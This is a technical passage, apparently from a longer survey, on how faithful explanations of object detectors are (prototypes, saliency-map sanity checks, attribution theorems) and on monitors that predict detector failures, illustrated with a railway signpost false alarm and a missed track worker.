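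The next table gives the accuracy (mAP) on COCO with a ResNet-50 feature extractor, averaged over three training runs. This mAP is also averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it isn't comparable with the PIEDet figures.

| Version | mAP | Active prototypes per location | Average share of the strongest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prototype layer | 40.0 | – | – |
| Standard | 38.0 | 300 | 34% |
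| Sparse | 36.7 | 8.5 | 37% |
| One prototype per location | 33.3 | 1 | 100% |

The standard version loses only two points, but its maps are the least complete. The strongest prototype at a location holds about a third of the total on average, so a map that shows only that prototype leaves out most of what the transformer receives. When the layer keeps a single prototype per location, the map can show everything the transformer receives, but the detector loses 6.7 points. Even then, the map doesn't show how the transformer turns the prototypes into boxes.

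### The displayed patch and the area actually used

The explanation "this looks like that" depends on showing the right part of the image. ProtoPNet locates a match by enlarging its coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image and drawing a rectangle around the highest 5% of the values. Carmichael and colleagues show that this rectangle can be badly wrong.

A cell's receptive field is usually much larger than this rectangle. In most of the earlier prototype classifiers, the average receptive field covered the entire image, and the smallest covered about 70%. A rectangle around the helmet suggests that the model compared only the helmet with the prototype, but the similarity may also have depended on the background. Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell describes the patch at the same relative position in the image, but nothing in the network guarantees this.

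PixPNet computes exactly which pixels can influence each cell of the feature map and displays that area. To keep the area small, it takes the features from an earlier layer of the network. It also replaces the final weights with a sum of the ten similarities for each class, which cuts the explanation of a bird label from 4,000 numbers to 10.

To test the displayed areas, Carmichael and colleagues started from an image of random noise and restored the real pixels in the order of a map's values until the original similarity returned. They used CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. For a network with an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image, the corrected map needed 13% of the pixels and the enlarged grid needed 84%. The corrected map needed fewer pixels on all ten networks tested.

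However, a small receptive field makes the classifier less accurate. This network identified 75.3% of the birds correctly, while the most accurate PixPNet, whose receptive field covered the whole image, reached 81.8%. ProtoPNet's 80.2% isn't directly comparable because it came from photographs cropped to the bird.

Carmichael and colleagues also require every prototype to correspond to an actual image patch, which neither PIEDet nor ProtoP-OD ensures. The receptive field also matters for both detectors. For example, a cell on the signpost's plate in a PIEDet map may be bright partly because of the post below the plate or the sky behind it.

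### How people rate the prototypes

A person may not see the resemblance even when the right patch is displayed. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested this in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The study compared six prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that extracts recurring image parts without classifying anything, using images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. The workers first had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of ten comparisons included two with known answers to catch careless workers.

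In the clarity test, workers saw two training images with highlighted prototypes from different methods and chose the image whose highlighted part better identified the subject. In the similarity test, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the part of a new image that it had matched, and chose the pair whose parts were conceptually closer. Workers could also answer "both" or "none" in either test. The percentages are how often workers selected a method, alone or as part of "both", in 1,304 clarity and 1,984 similarity comparisons.

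A third test measured whether people could predict the classifier's decision. Workers saw the classifier's ten strongest prototypes for an image, with the matching parts, relative strengths and class numbers. They then guessed which class it had chosen. The test used 607 explanations and left out ACE and ProtoTree, which don't combine prototypes in this way.

| Method | Clear prototype | Similar match | Decision predicted |
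|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

No method reached 50% on similarity, even though TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes were usually clear. Workers were asked to pick the closer pair, so they may have passed over an acceptable match for a better one. This may have lowered the figures somewhat, but the gap between clarity and similarity is still large. Elhadri and colleagues describe a case where ProtoTree assigned similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that look unlike the prototypes to a person.

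The high scores for predicting decisions are less impressive than they look, because the workers saw a class number beside every prototype and could add up the votes without judging any of the matches. The test also included only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the classifier's decision. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird images met this condition.

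Davoodi and colleagues explain why a classifier can be correct even when its matches look wrong. The image only has to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if it is far from all of them. With one prototype for each of the seven animal groups, TesNet classified about 88% of the images correctly, although its prototypes looked very unlike the parts they matched.

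### What a match tells an operator

Suppose the train's detector had proper part prototypes and showed the operator a helmet patch next to the signpost's plate. She would learn that the label "person" came largely from the helmet pattern, and she could expect the same mistake at other round plates. If the detector matched the plate to a patch of gravel instead, she would have good reason to distrust the detection.

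The similarity score doesn't show which property produced the match. If the detector compared colours, a yellow plate further along the line might cause no trouble, but if it compared shapes, the yellow plate would be as likely to stop the train as this one. A developer could recolour the plate in the image and check whether it still matches the prototype. Elhadri and colleagues also describe LucidPPN, a classifier that separates colour from shape and texture, but an operator still couldn't tell shape from texture.

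Several strong prototype matches may all rest on the same evidence. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) show a bird for which three of a classifier's four most active prototypes marked overlapping areas near the wing. Similarly, three matching helmet patches beside the plate would look like strong support for "person" but might all reflect the same round outline.

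A high similarity also doesn't mean that the pattern is a sensible reason for the label. One skin-lesion classifier in Elhadri and colleagues' survey learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. A person can at least recognise such a prototype as irrelevant, and the survey describes a tool, ProtoPDebug, that lets users flag it and trains the model not to learn it again. This mainly helps developers, because an operator can't retrain the detector during a shift. What she has learned about its prototypes may also not apply after retraining, because Elhadri and colleagues report that different training runs produce different ones.

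## Do saliency maps reflect what the detector learned?

Unlike a prototype, a saliency map could look sensible whatever the detector had learned. A developer could test for this by replacing the weights of the train's detector with random numbers and making a new map for the candidate box around the signpost. If the new map still highlighted the round plate, the original map would not be evidence that the trained detector relied on the plate.

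### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers:

- In the weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone.
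- In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them "right". Such a network has memorised the images and does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for a label that the network had only memorised.

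Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient both produced maps of a bird photograph in which the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs were scrambled, so some pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it. The table uses invented numbers for four pixels of the signpost image to show how this can happen.

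| | Plate | Post | Gravel | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, random weights | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product, trained weights | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Product, random weights | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The plate and the post stand out in both products because they are bright. A heat map that shows only the size of each value would look much the same for the trained and the random network.

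Some of the maps also look like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a trained model nor data. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that has a single 3 by 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero with ReLU and adds up the rest. Each pixel affects nine responses, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the positive ones. In an evenly coloured area, all nine responses have the same sign, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are positive, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too, and deeper networks may behave similarly.

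An edge drawing can still convince viewers, because an object's outline usually includes the parts they expect to matter. An operator who thinks the plate looks like a head will find the plate's outline in the drawing and take it as confirmation. User preference, which partly decided the ranking of methods in the DExT toolkit, is therefore a poor way to choose between them.

### The same tests on detectors

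Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, who developed DExT, then applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They used Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer one-stage detector EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. They produced saliency maps with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They randomised a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the weight variables, starting from the last layers, and examined maps for the class score separately from maps for the box coordinates.

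To judge the maps, they sampled 15 detections and looked for six properties in the maps of the fully randomised detector. Each property earned a point if present and cost a point if absent:

- the map doesn't look like an edge drawing;
- it doesn't highlight only the target object;
- it highlights more than one object;
- its texture differs from that of the original map;
- it has no artefacts, such as a checkerboard pattern;
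- its values cover a different range from those of the original map.

A combination of detector and method with at least one of these properties got an extra point, so the highest possible score was 7.

| | Guided backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

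SSD's maps lost points because they looked like edge drawings, and Faster R-CNN's because they had checkerboard patterns. With guided backpropagation, Faster R-CNN's maps also kept their texture and didn't spread to other objects. Its maps for the box coordinates failed in the same way as its maps for the class. In the examples made with guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, they failed for all four edges of the box.

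Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. The table supports this for SSD and EfficientDet-D0, whose scores are the same for every method, but for Faster R-CNN the method made a large difference. The comparison is also narrow, since all four methods use gradients. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation blocks no negative gradients there and works like plain gradients, which had already passed the 2018 tests. The score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 therefore isn't evidence for guided backpropagation.

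The paper's results section states that all combinations passed the weight test, but its captions and conclusion state that Faster R-CNN failed. The scoring rule probably explains the first claim, because a combination needs only one good property out of six to pass. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the pass or fail verdict.

The label test covered only SSD, trained on sonar images of marine debris. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a second copy with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates, until it reached a mean average precision of 80% on its own training images. The maps of the two copies differed, and no method failed. For a drink carton, the map was sharp with the correct labels and patchy with the random ones. For some other objects, only the texture and the strength of the values changed, so Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend testing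 each class separately. On maps rescaled like PIEDet's, an operator would not notice a change in strength. In their conclusion, they write that EfficientDet-D0 passed the label test, although they didn't include it in that test.

### Yona and Greenfeld's objection

A saliency map may stay the same under random weights because of the image it explains. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network also responds to it. The two maps are then similar even if the saliency method works perfectly.

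Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenters use to make the maps. To separate the two effects, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a network with random weights would not be expected to favor.

One of the revised tests used images of digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both differed from the map of a random network. Another test used pairs of small photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network was trained to label only the object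 from the first of two groups. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both halves. Plain gradients gave equally good maps, so the revised tests offer no reason to prefer either method.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But they don't make its maps of ordinary pictures more informative, because a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't show that training mattered, even when it highlights the right object. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, and only on classifiers. Their main criticism concerns the weight test.

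The objection probably applies less to detectors. COCO photographs often contain several objects, and each map explains only one detection, so the maps of a trained and a random detector should usually differ. A photograph filled by one large person would still have the same problem as an image of a digit.

### Why deletion and insertion scores are disputed

Deletion and insertion scores are measured on images with large holes, which are unlike the photographs the detector learned from. This makes the scores hard to interpret, although they seem more objective than judging texture by eye. If the "person" score drops sharply when a black square covers the plate, the square may have hidden evidence the detector used, or its sharp edges and dark shape may have disturbed the detector. The insertion score has the same weakness because it starts with a few isolated patches on an empty image. Training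 the detector on partly masked images would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different detector.

The colour of the fill can even reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose the signpost has a pale plate in front of dark trees and a dark post in front of a pale wall. A black fill makes the plate disappear into the trees but leaves a dark upright shape where the post was. A white fill leaves a pale patch where the plate was but makes the post disappear into the wall. Map A ranks the plate first and map B ranks the post first. With invented similarities to the original detection, and a similarity of 0 once both parts are gone, the scores are:

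| | Similarity after removing the first part | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill, map A | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Black fill, map B | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| White fill, map A | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| White fill, map B | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Map A scores better than map B with a black fill but worse with a white one, although neither the maps nor the detector have changed. Yamauchi and colleagues tested blurring as an alternative to their usual black fill. But a blurred plate is still round, so blurring may leave some of the evidence in place.

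Rankings also depend on the detector and on which score the experimenters use. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, D-RISE beat ODAM on insertion for DETR on COCO (0.839 against 0.659), but ODAM was ahead for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC (0.849 against 0.783). This could be a real difference, since ODAM uses the detector's internal features and D-RISE doesn't. On the same set of objects that DETR had labelled wrongly, D-RISE was far better on insertion (0.627 against 0.413), while ODAM was slightly better on deletion, where lower is better (0.243 against 0.256). A map can be good on one score and poor on the other because insertion rewards finding regions that are sufficient for the detection, while deletion rewards finding regions that are necessary for it.

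Padmanabhan and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who ran sanity checks on such scores and found them unreliable as measures of faithfulness. A large difference that holds across several fills and detectors is still useful evidence, but a difference of a few hundredths with one fill colour is not a good reason to choose one method over another.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

A saliency map is most valuable when it shows that a model relies on something irrelevant. Petsiuk and colleagues found such a cue, a blue dot, in their D-RISE map, and Yamauchi and colleagues found a square marker in theirs, but both groups had planted the cues and knew where to look.

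Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know about the cue. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they gave the training images of one class a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If the classifier then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, they called it spurious. In a normal classifier, fewer than 10% switched for any cue.

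They then measured the visual similarity between maps with SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for the hospital tag in the hand X-rays, from which the classifier had to estimate bone age.

| | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the tag: similarity of its map to an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
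| Classifier ignores the tag: similarity of its map to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the two classifiers' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier used the tag. All four methods highlighted it when the classifier used it, and only somewhat less when the classifier ignored it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the classifier that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71).

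The last row describes a developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines images without it. A map can't highlight a missing tag, so the only warning would be something odd elsewhere in the map. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps for both classifiers. The other methods' maps differed more, but a developer normally has no clean copy of the classifier for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the problem with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur.

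The study also covered two kinds of explanation that don't use heat maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It revealed the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user tested for them. When the classifier relied on the cue and the test image had it, a ranking of training images by influence functions contained more images with the cue.

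Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence rankings, so participants became more doubtful but didn't reject the classifier. When the researchers warned them about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad and influence rankings.

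*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither mask-based maps nor detectors, so D-RISE might do better. Still, a developer who wants to use saliency maps to find bad cues should first list the likely ones, such as orange vests, platform edges and raindrops on the lens, and make maps for images that contain them.

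### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

Some methods have mathematical properties that seem to make them more trustworthy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these properties together rule out the guarantee a user would want.

A method is complete if the values it gives to all the features (here, pixels or regions) add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others.

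If the only feature is the plate's brightness, which is 0.9 in the image and 0 in the baseline, then by completeness its attribution equals the "person" score at brightness 0.9 minus the score at brightness 0. The table shows three invented detectors.

| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.85 | Score at 0.90 | Score at 0.95 | Value given to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
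| Detector B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detector C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A and B have the same value, but dimming the plate slightly leaves the score unchanged in A and raises it in B. A and C respond identically to small changes from the actual brightness, yet one has a value of 0.6 and the other 0, because the value depends on the score at the baseline, which is far from the actual brightness.

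The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user sees only the values and must decide between two behaviours of the model near the image, such as reacting to the plate or not. Sensitivity is the rate at which she recognises the first behaviour, and specificity is the rate for the second, each measured on the model for which that rate is lowest. According to the theorem, sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule for reading the values can guarantee a better result than a coin toss.

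The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A black image satisfies this for a bright plate.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

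The result covers the integrated gradients maps in DExT. It probably also covers the detector methods BSED and FSOD, to the extent that they keep both properties, since they use Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't cover D-RISE or Grad-CAM, whose values don't have to add up in this way. This doesn't show that those two methods are reliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there is still no theory of mask-based methods.

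The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that a particular map is wrong, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on classifiers of digits, clothes and small photographs. Each method had to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all about as accurate as random guessing. This test is harsh for heat maps because people read them by region and a single pixel rarely has much effect.

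Their alternative is to change the feature many times and record the model's output. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.6<sup>n</sup> of detecting this with n runs, or 92% with five. The same test for ten separate pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, or almost five minutes at the speed of Petsiuk and colleagues' YOLOv3. Testing the plate as a whole therefore takes far fewer runs than testing each of its pixels.

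### What the tests would establish about the signpost map

Suppose a saliency method passes all the empirical tests on the train's detector, and its map for the false alarm highlights the plate. The weight and label tests would show that the method's maps depend on what the detector learned, so this map probably does more than trace the plate's outline. The cue tests would show that the method can highlight a visible cue and usually doesn't when the detector ignores it. These results describe the method over many images, and this map could be an exception.

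A good deletion score for the map would show that covering the highlighted parts in the map's order, with the fill used in the test, quickly removes the detection. A developer can check the plate more directly by replacing it in turn with black, white, a blur and a patch of the trees behind it, and running the detector on each version. If the confidence falls from 0.71 to below the threshold of 0.5 every time, the false alarm in this frame very likely depended on the plate.

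As with a prototype match, the developer still wouldn't know which property of the plate mattered. To predict whether the next signpost will stop the train, she would have to change the plate's shape, brightness and position one at a time and run the detector on images of other posts along the line.

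## Missed objects and unfamiliar scenes

All the checks on the signpost start from a box the detector drew, but it drew no box around the crouching track worker. A saliency map needs an output to explain, and a search for similar training objects needs a region of the image to compare. When the detector misses an object, someone has to specify the object's location and class before either method can be used.

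### Two ways to explain a miss

One option is to explain a candidate that the detector discarded. The best candidate box around the worker had a "person" score of 0.34. A developer who can read the candidates before the threshold and NMS remove them can apply a gradient method such as ODAM to this score, as for a reported detection. The map would show which parts of the image contributed to the score, but not what kept it from being higher, because ODAM sets negative values to zero.

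The developer also has to pick the right candidate out of thousands. Showing the operator every candidate that scores above 0.3 would reveal the worker, but it would also show many more false boxes, because it amounts to lowering the threshold.

The other option is to draw a box around the worker by hand, label it "person" and use it as the target in D-RISE. D-RISE then compares the box with the candidates from the masked images as usual. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't explain such a box, because the network has no output there to start from. In their example, the detector missed a backpack, and the map for the hand-drawn box highlighted the backpack's straps.

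They suggest that if the map highlights parts of the object, the detector still responds to useful features and the failure probably happened in a later step such as NMS, but if it highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the features. However, Miller and colleagues traced most failures to a classifier that scored a well-placed candidate as background. A map that highlights the worker's head and shoulders would also fit this cause, since the detector may respond to those features too weakly for the score to reach the threshold.

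A blank map is also ambiguous. If the supplier's software returns only boxes above the threshold, D-RISE never receives the weaker candidate boxes for the worker. Most masks then get a weight of zero, even if one of those boxes scored just below the threshold.

The cause of a miss may even be in the coldest part of the map. Suppose the equipment cabinet next to the worker confuses the detector, with these invented similarities to the hand-drawn box:

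| Visible parts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Worker without cabinet | 0.60 |
| Worker and cabinet | 0.30 |
| Cabinet without worker | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the worker's score is the average of the two runs that show him, 0.45, and the cabinet's score is 0.175. The gravel, which has no effect, gets the average of all the runs, 0.25. A viewer who looks only at the bright areas would overlook the cabinet, although the worker is much easier to detect without it. The developer can confirm the cabinet's effect by covering it and running the detector again.

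Both options require that someone already suspects the miss. An operator who has spotted the worker will stop the train at once and has no use for a map that takes a minute or more to produce. The map can help a developer who wants to prevent future misses.

### A distance cut-off for unfamiliar scenes

A search for similar training images can run even when no one suspects a missed object, if it compares whole frames instead of boxes. But like a search on single objects, it returns the closest match, however distant. For a flooded track, it might return a wet road, which the operator's screen would display the same way as a close match.

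A distance cut-off would let the system report that it has no match. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a version that averages the detector's features over the whole image and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image. Using the fifth-nearest image reduces the chance that a few odd training images will make a strange frame seem familiar.

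Suppose the developer finds that 5% of ordinary frames have a distance above 0.55 and sets the cut-off there. The signpost frame has a distance of 0.35, so the operator sees the retrieved images as usual. The tunnel frame has a distance of 0.62, so she gets a warning instead and may look at the video more closely.

The cut-off also produces many false warnings. If the system checks one frame every ten seconds, it checks 3,600 frames in a ten-hour shift. Suppose the detector misses a person in four of them and the cut-off flags three of those four. It also flags 5% of the other 3,596 frames, or about 180. Less than 2% of the 183 warnings then concern a missed person, and the operator gets a false one every three or four minutes. If only 1% of ordinary frames exceed 0.65, raising the cut-off to this value would reduce the false warnings to about 36, but the system would no longer flag the tunnel.

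Distance is also a poor guide to misses. An empty track under snow may be unfamiliar but harmless, while the detector may miss a half-hidden worker in a familiar scene. Zimmermann and colleagues called a COCO image unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. Distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 54.3%, which is the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher warning score than a random safe one, compared with 50% for random guessing. The AUROC averaged 68.9% on six sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather.

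### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues' own method, KGFP, trains a monitor on the detector's known misses instead of measuring how unfamiliar an image is. KGFP compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images.

1. KGFP takes YOLOv8's feature maps at three resolutions and a list of 768 numbers in which DINO summarises the whole image.
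2. One small network merges the feature maps, combines them with DINO's summary and reduces the result to 64 numbers. Another reduces DINO's summary to 64 numbers.
3. KGFP computes the cosine between the two short lists.
4. If the cosine is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 33 degrees, it rejects the image as unsafe.

Training adjusts only the small networks, so that the cosine is high when YOLOv8 found every person in an image and low when it missed someone. The cosine between two random lists of 64 numbers is nearly always near zero. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that KGFP will therefore tend to warn when an input is unlike the networks' training images.

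The test of KGFP used 2,693 COCO images with 10,777 people. The threshold was set on other images so that KGFP wrongly rejected 5% of the safe ones. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted.

KGFP doesn't change any detections, so this increase doesn't mean that YOLOv8 found more people. Suppose a detector finds everyone in 100 images with one person each, but only four of the ten people in each of 20 crowd scenes. It has found 180 of 300 people, or 60%. A monitor that rejects all the crowd scenes raises the figure to 100% on the remaining images, but an operator then has to check 20 images with 200 people. The COCO test images contain four people on average, and a single missed person makes an image unsafe, so part of KGFP's gain may come from rejecting crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of the images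 it rejected. On a railway line, where most frames show one person or nobody, the gain could be quite different.

The next table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images.

| | COCO | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

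KGFP's large advantage on COCO nearly disappears on unfamiliar images, and on sketches the simple distance does better. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which claims about 85% for novel scenes as well. In bad weather, the condition that matters most to a railway, YOLOv8 still missed 28.6% of the people in images that KGFP had accepted as safe.

The angle contributes little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the cosine with an ordinary small classifier, the result on COCO was still 83.7%. A classifier trained on the same safe and unsafe labels but with only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on this detector's own misses and features. KGFP also has to run DINO on each image it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay this adds, but suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

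A monitor can warn the operator even when nobody suspects a missed object, which an explanation can't do. But KGFP gives only one result for the whole frame and doesn't show where the problem is or the reason for the warning, so the operator at the tunnel would have to search the video herself.

### Rules about image properties

A monitor can give a reason if it uses properties that people understand, such as brightness. *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, developed by the German Aerospace Center and the Italian National Research Council.

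The dataset contains 1,924 drone images of people on mostly grassy ground, taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres. A program computes several properties of each image, and a label records whether the person detector performed well or badly on it. A classifier then learns if-then rules that link the properties to the detector's performance. A hypothetical rule is "if brightness is below 40 and contrast is below 15, performance is bad". When a new image doesn't satisfy the rules for good performance, the monitor raises an alert.

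In one of Narteni and colleagues' examples, a detector worked correctly on an aerial photograph but missed a person in a darkened, noisy copy. If an alert gave darkness as the reason, the operator could switch on a floodlight or slow the train. When Narteni and colleagues used the rules to filter out images on which the detector was expected to perform badly, precision and recall improved. As with KGFP, the improvement comes from leaving out difficult images.

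The rules depend on how well the detector performed, unlike a simple check that brightness stays within the range of the training images. A strange-looking image isn't always a difficult one, as Miller and colleagues found with photographs taken in poor light, so a general alert for darkness could produce many needless warnings. However, the rules can only use properties that somebody chose to compute. If the detector missed the track worker because he was crouching, and the frame has normal brightness and contrast, no rule based on brightness and contrast will catch the error.

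### Finding patterns in past errors

Developers can also look for patterns in past errors. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that groups a detector's misses and false alarms and describes each group in words. The tool uses test images with hand-drawn boxes, so the misses are already known.

For every miss, VISLIX crops out the true box and a region twice its size, which shows the surroundings. For a false alarm, it uses the detector's box instead. The image model BLIP-2 turns both crops into lists of numbers, which VISLIX joins and compresses to ten numbers. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of similar errors and leaves out isolated ones. VISLIX also adds nearby correct detections to each group to estimate how often the detector fails in such situations.

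LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, first answers fixed questions about each error in a group, such as what the weather is like and whether something blocks the view of the object. The language model GPT-3.5 then generates up to ten more questions for LLaVA and gives the most likely reason for the error. To describe the group, GPT-3.5 summarises the most typical reasons.

None of these models has access to the detector's features. The groups depend on similarity in BLIP-2's features, and the reasons are guesses based on the pictures. A description such as "motorcycles block the view of cars" may be plausible without reflecting why the detector missed the cars.

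Six machine-learning experts who worked on driver assistance systems tried VISLIX on four Fast R-CNN detectors, trained to find cars, people, chairs and dogs. Each expert explored the errors of two detectors for 30 minutes and rated the written explanations for the other two. They agreed that an explanation was correct for its group in 65% of cases, were neutral in 21% and disagreed in 14%.

The experts found that one group of the car detector's errors came from airports and another, with a precision of only 12%, involved motorcycles. They named people sitting on the chairs as the main cause of the chair detector's failures. One expert suspected that snow was a problem and searched for "Car in the snow weather", which returned five false alarms and eight misses. VISLIX gave this group a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections, so the evidence is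 limited. The experts also noticed that some apparent errors were labelling mistakes, such as when the detector had found a real car that nobody had marked.

Two experts criticised the explanations as superficial, and some were wrong. According to one explanation, the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, these objects had hidden part of the dog, or the bounding box had covered only part of it. VISLIX also explained very small objects badly, which is a serious weakness when the objects are distant people on a track.

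Yan and colleagues then tested whether the groups could help repair the person detector. They picked eight groups of its errors, retrieved training images that resembled them, and trained the detector on these images for one more round. Its mean average precision rose from 75.4 to 78.8, and it missed fewer people in all eight groups. After an extra round on the original training set, the score fell to 72.7. The gains may be somewhat overstated because they were measured on the same test images in which VISLIX had found the groups.

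A railway could run VISLIX on a year of checked recordings and might find a group of misses in which workers crouch beside cabinets. The developer could then add such images to the training data, and operators could learn to watch for these scenes. But VISLIX can't include a miss that nobody has noticed, and it would leave out the first miss of a new kind as an isolated error.

### How people judge a train's misses

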